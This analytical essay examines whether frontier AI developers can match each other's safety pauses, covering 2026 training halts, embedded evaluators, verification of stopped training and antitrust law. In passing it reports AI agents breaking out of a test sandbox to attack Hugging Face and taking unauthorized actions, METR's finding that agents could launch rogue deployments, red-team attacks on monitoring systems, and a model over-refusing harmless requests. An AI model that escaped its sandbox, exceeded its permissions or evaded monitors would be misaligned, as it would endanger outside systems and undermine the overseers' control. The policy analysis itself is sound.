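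Several of these stops were over, or nearly over, before the public heard of them. Competitors who hadn't learned of a stop privately couldn't have matched it, so their failure to do so isn't evidence of whether they were willing.

News of a restart can be slow too. Suppose a competitor had a rule of pausing whenever OpenAI was publicly known to be paused. In July and August, it would have kept training throughout OpenAI's two-week RL pause. In September, it would have stopped on the 25th, paused alongside OpenAI for six days, and then stayed paused alone for another 22 until OpenAI disclosed the restart. Its pause would have lasted 28 days, compared with 11 for OpenAI's. A company that expects this has good reason not to adopt the rule, even if it trusts OpenAI completely.

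OpenAI had reported its August restart only four days after it happened, so the lag depends partly on what a company chooses to announce. Promising to report restarts within a day would be a small burden for a company and would make its pauses much easier to match.

The news was also sometimes wrong, and the models in which firms watch each other don't account for such errors. Some press accounts of Altman's reply to Amodei on 12 September described OpenAI's largest run as still on hold, two weeks after it had restarted. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic hadn't said when it would resume external tests, although Anthropic's post says it had already resumed them. In September, an OpenAI employee wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped, which sounds broader than the official wording about use with tools.

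### Whether rivals matched the restraint

The clearest effect of one company on the other in 2026 came from an incident, before either had announced a pause. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted its review and showed that it needed to strengthen the sandbox itself. It later used details OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its own models. Anthropic learned from the incident that its own tests might be dangerous. In the terms of the earlier models, it revised its estimate of the risk, which is different from trusting that OpenAI would hold back.

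Anthropic's RL pause must have started before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August, because it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, when it became public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had done "the same" as its rival, but OpenAI's announcement can't have caused the pause. It may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose it.

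The two companies were probably holding back at the same time without the public knowing about either pause. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. At about that time, some of its training was still paused or had only just resumed. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. Anyone at OpenAI who relied on public information would have concluded that its main competitor was carrying on as usual.

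OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for another ten days anyway. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI will hold back for a few weeks without an assurance from its rivals, at least after an incident of its own. It doesn't show that OpenAI would do so for months.

Neither company named a competitor in its conditions for restarting. OpenAI wanted to close a security gap and test its defences, while Anthropic wanted a working classifier and reviewed environments. In its post, Anthropic distinguishes decisions within one company to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole industry, which it says needs coordination with government. Both companies' pauses were therefore short and unilateral, and did not test the conditional restraint that their executives describe in public.

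It is harder to tell whether anyone exploited a pause. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between them in the six weeks to 18 November, so OpenAI's September pause didn't lead to a general slowdown in releases. But a model released in October had probably been in development for months, so release dates can't show whether a rival took advantage of the pause. That would require evidence that the rival sped up training or brought forward a launch after hearing of it.

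OpenAI still competed with Anthropic for customers during the same launch in which it was cautious about access to Astra. On 3 September, two days after warning that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, OpenAI published the model's test scores beside those of Anthropic's models. It then revised several of the figures. Forlini (2026) reported that in some cases Astra's scores rose and Anthropic's fell.

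### Other reasons to stop

A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems may face lawsuits or investigations, and it can't rely on results from a research environment that its agents can escape. So even a company with no competitors would probably have stopped some of this work.

Contractors can also make it harder to tell why developers paused. Anthropic's incidents happened in Irregular's test environments, and Anthropic responded by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new security practices. If one contractor works for several developers, a single fault could make them all halt their tests in the same week. An outsider might mistake this for cooperation, even though no developer was responding to another.

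The government could have influenced OpenAI's decision to delay Astra. The week OpenAI announced the delay, the administration was briefing selected companies on a process for evaluating models before release. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid launching a model that officials might object to, especially after what had happened to Anthropic in June. OpenAI attributed the delay to its own policy and test results, which is plausible, but either motive would have led to the same decision.

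Both companies also expected to sell shares to the public, and an accident just before the sale could be very expensive. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. His view supports Amodei's claim that staff can push a company towards restraint, but it is one outsider's opinion.

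A planned launch date could also explain some of the timing. OpenAI hadn't published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how long it delayed the model. The delay was 27 days, the time between the 7 August warning and the launch announcement, only if OpenAI had been ready to release Astra on 7 August. If it had always planned to launch in September, the delay could have been close to zero.

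### Withholding a model, in 2019 and now

OpenAI had tried withholding a model long before Astra. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, and released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own full-size copy in August, which made the restriction much less effective more than two months before OpenAI lifted it.

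OpenAI announced the model and its decision together, so that restriction was public from the first day. The limited releases of 2026 were also public, and outsiders can still check who can buy a model. Pauses in training are much harder to see. In 2019, the danger also lay almost entirely in what the public might do with GPT-2, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before any release, a risk that remains even if the developer keeps such a model from customers.

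Copying is harder now, since two students couldn't train a frontier model, but well-funded rivals can still catch up. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because of its cyber abilities, and by August OpenAI had a model that it feared had reached a critical level. Withholding a model therefore seems to gain months before another company has one that raises similar concerns.

When that happened, OpenAI also restricted Astra's most dangerous functions. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had been tightening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, before Anthropic's decision on Mythos. Two companies that build similarly dangerous models might also arrive at similar restrictions independently. A company that sold unrestricted access to such a model while its competitors held back would be a better test.

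### How much the record can show

The nine cases in the table come from two companies, and four of them trace back to the single attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, Anthropic might not have searched its test records, and OpenAI might have trained through the summer. The cases therefore can't give a reliable estimate of how often a developer holds back or how likely a rival is to respond.

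They are also cases the companies chose to publish. A developer that found a similar problem and kept training would have had little reason to announce it. Outsiders also cannot count the pauses a company considered and rejected, which would be the natural comparison.

The record shows that a leading developer can stop important work for two weeks and still launch a flagship model soon afterwards. Competition therefore doesn't make short unilateral pauses impossible. We don't know whether a rival would join in, because in most cases rivals had no time to. OpenAI's September pause was both public and in force for only six days, and Anthropic took seven days just to announce that it had stopped its cyber tests.

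Competitors have time to respond to Anthropic's pretraining delay because they heard about it early and it lasts for weeks. On 30 November, the day Amodei gave the details, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capability. These limits would bind every company later but wouldn't by themselves delay OpenAI's next training run. Google had probably trained the Gemini 4 models it released that autumn before Anthropic's prospectus appeared. The first training runs that OpenAI or Google could have rescheduled in response wouldn't produce models until 2027.

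## What firms can find out about one another

A company that wants to match a rival's restraint needs to know how capable the rival's best models are and whether the rival has really slowed down. Public information gives a fairly good picture of a model's capabilities once it is on sale. It reveals much less about models that a company keeps to itself, and very little about whether training has stopped.

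### What reaches a rival, and when

Released models are the easiest to study, since anyone who can buy access can test them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models without involvement from the Chinese companies that made them. A developer can't shape a test that its rival designs and runs in private. But the developer decides which models to release and when, and it can train them to do well on public benchmarks.

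Released models can also make a follower look closer to the leaders than it is. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek could presumably compare V4 only with models that others had released. If the leaders' internal models were three months ahead of their released ones, the true gap was six to nine months.

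For most new models, the developer publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card can include information that no customer could find out, such as how the model behaved during training. But it usually comes out with the model, and the developer chooses what goes into it.

Outside evaluators are harder to influence, but their reports seldom come out sooner. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (the British one is now the AI Security Institute) published tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that they used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview as reference models. The new Claude completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks, more than GPT-4o. OpenAI could see how two of its models compared with a competitor's on tests that neither company had run. The institutes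 had tested Claude before its release, but that gave OpenAI no early warning. Similarly, METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model.

Firms can learn more about a rival's restraint from hiring. Someone who moves from one developer to another knows whether their old team had paused its work when they left. But that knowledge is out of date within weeks, and confidentiality agreements forbid them to share much of it. Rivals can see job advertisements as soon as they are posted. A developer that suddenly advertises for dozens of security engineers is probably doing more security work, though it may be in no hurry to fill the posts.

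Leaks can be faster than any of these. For instance, the Axios report in November about staff fears at OpenAI and Anthropic concerned internal models that had no system card. Companies try to prevent leaks. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy provided for searching its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A company could also plant a leak to make itself look more cautious or further ahead, and rivals would struggle to distinguish it from a real one.

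Data centres are almost impossible to hide because they take a year or more to build and need land, permits and power lines. Competitors usually learn of them long before they open, and can tell how much computing power a company will have, but not whether it will use that power to train models or serve customers. When a company rents computing power, the data centre's owner can see more of how it is used than any other outsider. Musk's company, for instance, can presumably see how heavily Anthropic uses the data centres it rents from them, although a contract may restrict what Musk's company does with that information.

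The next table applies all this to the forms of restraint in the first section, from the most visible to the least.

| Form of restraint | Visibility | What a rival can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | High | Who can buy the model | What approved customers receive |
| Stronger safeguards | High for released models | Which requests the model refuses | Safeguards on use inside the company |
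| Outside checking | Medium | Who the evaluators are and what they publish | The evidence they can't publish |
| Delayed release | Low | The date of release | Whether the model was ready earlier |
| Longer testing | Low | The dates that the company or its evaluators give | Whether testing held anything up |
| Pause in training | Very low | Announcements, and perhaps a later gap in releases | When it began, what it covered and whether it is over |
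| Pacing | Very low | Slower improvement, months afterwards | Whether the company chose to go slower or ran into difficulties |

Executives mostly want to coordinate pauses and pacing, which are the hardest for other firms to observe. A company could easily adopt a policy of matching a rival's sales restrictions, but to match the rival's pace, it would have to rely largely on what the rival told it.

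### Internal models

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies also shared the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

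METR finished its assessment on 16 March and published it on 19 May, so the findings were at least two months old when they came out. The assessment also included little about any one company, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR probably knew more that spring about how the four companies compared than any of them did.

Participants could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. xAI doesn't appear among them, and an outsider can't tell whether METR never asked it, it refused, or it dropped out.

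A later investigation shows that a company can keep a finished model to itself for months. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and saw test scores for three unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training one of them, codenamed Model 2, in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The model was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least 97 days after its training ended.

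METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had also been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, so 97 days of progress equaled about six months at the old rate.

Competitors could have worked out some of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that the internal models make a real difference to the picture of Anthropic's progress. Someone who saw only the public models could believe that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and was otherwise advancing at its old rate.

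The two figures are statistically close, though, since the 95% confidence interval around METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. So a competitor that had read the system card would have had a reasonable idea of Anthropic's pace, but it couldn't have known how far Anthropic had already got, which is what matters in a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when such progress stays hidden for longer.

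Testing a model just before its release also misses any harm it does earlier. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it describes this as testing ahead of a launch. Evaluators learn little from these versions about models that are further from release.

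### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

The access was modest. Each company tested models that the other had already released, through the programming interface that outside software developers use. Each relaxed some of its own models' safety filters, which would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic couldn't run any test that required access to the private reasoning of the other company's models.

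Anthropic ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini as on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It looked at whether the models flattered users, helped with crimes, tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative or could undermine human oversight. In the largest part of the work, a version of Claude acted out invented situations with each model, often over dozens of messages. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model had produced them.

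OpenAI's o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best public models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The tests used Anthropic's tools and a Claude judge, and Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons, partly because they knew their own models better. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models harder to trick than general chat models.

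OpenAI (2025) presented the exercise as a way to test each company's models against new and challenging scenarios. Each company's choice of tests showed the other which kinds of misbehaviour it took seriously. Anthropic also learned about weaknesses in its own models from OpenAI's results and improved its tools. But the exercise covered only released models, and neither company learned from it how the other secured its internal models, how fast it was training the next one, or what would make it stop.

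The results were also partly out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had by then launched GPT-5 and said that it flattered users much less.

I would therefore treat the exercise as good evidence that rivals can criticise each other's products without falling out, but as very weak evidence about restraint. The companies exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and neither had to reveal much. They don't seem to have repeated it. The most similar later exercise is METR's pilot in early 2026, which went further by covering internal models at four companies. But those companies showed their models to METR rather than to each other, and METR couldn't pass on most of what it saw.

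### Outsiders with employee-like access

The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei's September essay proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic made its pledge unilaterally, and OpenAI matched it the same day.

Anthropic began 33 days later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, with roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business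 of the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI took 65 days to name its assessors, listing Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test OpenAI's monitoring, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

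Apollo set out its terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and they are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague who works on risk | Staff without prior approval can't discuss anything substantive until Apollo has involved OpenAI |
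| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which Anthropic has to define in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
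| Right to object | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Both arrangements lead to public reports, so rivals read the same version as everyone else, after the company has redacted it. Neither company has described a way for evaluators to warn a competitor directly.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have far less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees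 (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### Whether the pledge is a costly signal

Making the promise took little effort, but carrying it out takes staff time, risks leaks and can be embarrassing. Less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR published its finding that the company was speeding up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this investigation had begun before the September pledge and was separate from it, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But it still shows what a company risks when it lets outsiders in. A developer with something to hide would have a lot to lose from such access, so I would take Anthropic's openness fairly seriously.

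OpenAI's openness is less informative so far. Its access is narrower, and it had agreed to independent assessments anyway under the White House accord.

A company could give evaluators every document it has and still race, as long as it didn't mind people knowing. Anthropic gave METR access and went on accelerating. Embedded evaluators can help rivals learn of a slowdown sooner, but they don't by themselves make a company more likely to stop if others do.

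### Selection, payment and confidentiality

The companies choose who evaluates them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, said such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details. To address this, Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, sufficient access and the freedom to publish, and bars them from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Anthropic compares the scheme to the supervision of big banks, where examiners work on the premises, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

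METR accepts no payment from the companies for its assessments, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August. But it does accept free use of their models and, above all, it needs the companies to give it access. METR acknowledges that this affected its spring pilot, in which it rarely contested redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that wasn't central to its assessment. An evaluator that takes no money from companies may still word its findings cautiously for fear of losing access.

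Confidentiality is the hardest of the three problems. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since METR, which works inside both companies, had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

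METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, leaving readers without it. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown others how to go faster.

He has a point, and a competitor deciding whether to hold back needs to know only how fast Anthropic is moving, not its roadmap or methods. METR published its estimate of that pace without revealing the methods. A halt in training could be checked the same way.

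### Checking that training has stopped

Suppose that two companies agree to stop all large training runs and appoint an evaluator whom both trust. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. It lists every data centre that each company owns or rents, and checks the list against chip purchases, electricity bills and rental contracts.
2. It accounts for the computing power, by establishing how much went to customers, how much to permitted research and how much stood idle.
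3. It takes a digital fingerprint of each company's models at the start. A fingerprint of this kind is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what is in it. The evaluator can later check whether the company is still using the same models.
4. It tells the other company only whether the halt is holding, has ended or can't be confirmed, and does so within a day of any change.

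Neither company would see the other's code, data or customers. The difficulty is accounting for enough of each company's chip use. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A forbidden training run that needs 20,000 chips for 90 days would use 43.2 million. If the evaluator can account for all but 2% of the monthly total, the company can hide 1.44 million chip-hours a month and would need 30 months to complete the run secretly. If 20% is unaccounted for, it would need three months.

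Smaller runs are much harder to rule out. With the same 2% error, the company could take just nine days to complete a hidden experiment one hundredth the size of the big run. A power meter might not distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers, because a model spends much of its time producing text in both cases. Researchers could also keep inventing better training methods during the halt and use them as soon as it ended.

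Parts of this already work. Digital fingerprints and electricity meters are ordinary technology. METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and published that conclusion without the underlying figures. So an outsider can examine a company's computing power and publish useful findings without revealing its secrets.

But METR was studying a past trend, using data that Anthropic supplied, and it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems. To confirm a halt, an evaluator has to know that nothing else is running. At OpenAI, for example, METR will examine one selected training run, so it may learn a great deal about that run and still not know whether OpenAI has another.

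An evaluator would also have to rely on records the company controls. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI also found weaknesses. Both companies wanted their monitoring to work, whereas a company cheating on a halt would want it to fail.

METR's list of published work, which runs to 5 November, includes no exercise meant to confirm that a developer had stopped training. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model would be a convenient first case, because METR already has six people on site at Anthropic and a large training run would be difficult to hide from them. If Anthropic let METR announce the date the run begins, OpenAI and Google would know whether the delay had lasted as long as Amodei said it would, and Anthropic would reveal nothing else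 about the model.

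## Joint arrangements and competition law

Anthropic would be making a decision about its own information if it let METR announce when its next training run begins. But an arrangement in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all agreed to wait for that announcement would be an agreement among competitors, which is suspect under American competition law. The developers have set up or signed several joint arrangements, but none commits them to wait in this way.

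### What the developers have joined

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest of these arrangements, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Members work on safety research and best practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats, flaws in models and worrying capabilities. A member can therefore expect a rival to pass on a newly discovered way of tricking models, but it has no similar reason to expect to hear when a rival starts or stops a training run.

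Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's September essay.

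They first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The most detailed account of what replaced it comes from 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relaying The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site. The new body would:

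- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety incidents
- define how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The founders had not decided exactly who would belong to the body or whether it would also test models itself, as a government centre already does. The first round of evaluations would not include Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to their models later if those models became capable enough. The working group was considering candidates for chief executive, some of whom had not yet been approached. The companies hoped to launch by early 2027, but as of 4 December they don't appear to have announced a launch, a leader or any enforcement powers.

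The comparison with FINRA overstates the power a purely private body would have over AI companies. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion matters because most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. An AI company that left a purely private body could keep selling its models. The other members would benefit somewhat from knowing it had left, but they couldn't count on the body to restrain it.

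The White House accord of 29 September has the widest membership at the frontier. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is voluntary, with no legal penalty for noncompliance. CNA reported that on 3 December the signatories and the administration set dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep its models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

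Competitors can easily check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, but they will find it harder to judge its minimum standards, because the White House statement doesn't mention a minimum that all six companies share. One signatory could require a person to approve every unusual network connection while another only logged them, and both could say they had complied.

Governments and companies issued the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Libnanews (2026) counts seven companies, including Microsoft. The call remains open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings,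 follow common technical standards and shut down systems that go wrong. The tests should cover misuse and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would be published in a directory. The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Penalty | Frontier developers missing | What a member can expect of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No outside auditor known | None known | Musk's company and the Chinese developers | Warnings about threats and flaws |
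| Planned standards body | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Not settled | Meta at first; Musk's company isn't among the founders | Nothing yet; later, comparable tests and incident reports |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a committee of each company's board | None in law | The Chinese developers | An auditor and internal controls by fixed dates |
| Paris call | Independent testers | None announced | Google and Meta | Some published test results and early warnings |

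Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four. Meta's choices are consistent with the views of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Signatories to the accord agree to little more than that, since each sets up its own controls.

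On 4 December, King Charles III presented a further set of industry-backed principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attending. The principles call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms but aren't meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

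As reported, none of these arrangements requires a company to slow down when another does. They could help companies learn about each other's incidents and test results sooner, and a directory of comparable results would help a company judge how careful its rivals are. But the arrangements do very little to show whether a rival would stop if it saw others stop.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

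Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines what this ban would mean for a coordinated pause.

A court would first ask whether the companies had agreed to anything. A company that stops training for its own reasons hasn't made an agreement, even if its rivals stop the same week. Competition law therefore doesn't prevent a company from pausing alone, so it can't be the reason a company declines to.

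If there was an agreement, the court would ask what it restricted. Judges weigh most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and output includes the development and availability of products as well as the quantity sold.

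Suppose five companies each plan to release a better model in March but agree to wait until September. For six months, their customers have to keep using the old models. No company has to cut its prices or rush to release an improvement, because it knows that customers can't leave for something better. Competition lawyers would recognise this harm from cases in which manufacturers agree to produce less. The companies' motive is different, but under the per se rule a court wouldn't consider it.

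Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court described output limits among competitors as ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some things. It still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies would struggle to use the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

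Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so a defendant can't win by arguing that its industry is an exception.

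AI developers could reply that their risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so developers would have to rely on the scale of the danger, and judges would have to accept forecasts that experts dispute. A shared safety test would be easier to defend because it would help buyers compare models and so improve competition.

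The companies' lawyers also have to consider the cost of being sued. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so the defendants could owe $3 billion for an agreement that cost customers $1 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials choose not to.

The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how it is designed. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to join a pause, and high if the companies sign a formal agreement. It is somewhere in between if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, because one company's failed test still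 delays another's product.

A date for stopping, a duty to notify the other developers and a punishment for cheating make a pause reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on press reports and public statements, and on no internal documents. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat the essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns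 are fake.

Their case looks weak on the replies alone, since none contained a specific promise about speed. Stronger evidence came three days later, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But those talks seem to have been about safety standards, and it isn't clear that anyone discussed how fast to train. In late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could move its part of the dispute to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

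Whether or not the suit has merit, it gives executives a reason to be vague. A chief executive who announced "we will stop on 1 March if Google does" would help Google plan but would also give the plaintiffs strong evidence. An executive who declines to say what the company would do if its rivals stopped may therefore be following legal advice rather than showing unwillingness to stop, so this silence is weak evidence about how much the companies trust each other.

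### Which kinds of cooperation are safer

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI, under which developers could exchange incident reports, flaws in models, examples of misuse and defensive techniques. They would run a greater risk of breaking antitrust law if they discussed capabilities, training investment, release dates or the pace of innovation.

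The next table lists the legal risk of various acts and what a rival would learn from each about restraint. The ratings are rough, and any of these acts could become riskier if a company used it as cover for a secret deal.

| Act | Antitrust risk | What a rival learns about restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaws, threats and incident reports | Low | How dangerous the models are, but not what others will do about it |
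| Pausing alone and announcing it | Low | That the company has stopped, if the news is prompt |
| Using a common safety test, with each company deciding what to do about the result | Low to medium | How careful each company's models are |
| Agreeing on a test score that a model must reach before release | Medium to high | Which models rivals will hold back |
| Exchanging private training plans or release dates | High | How fast each rival intends to go |
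| Agreeing to stop together, with penalties | Highest | When rivals will stop, and what happens if they don't |

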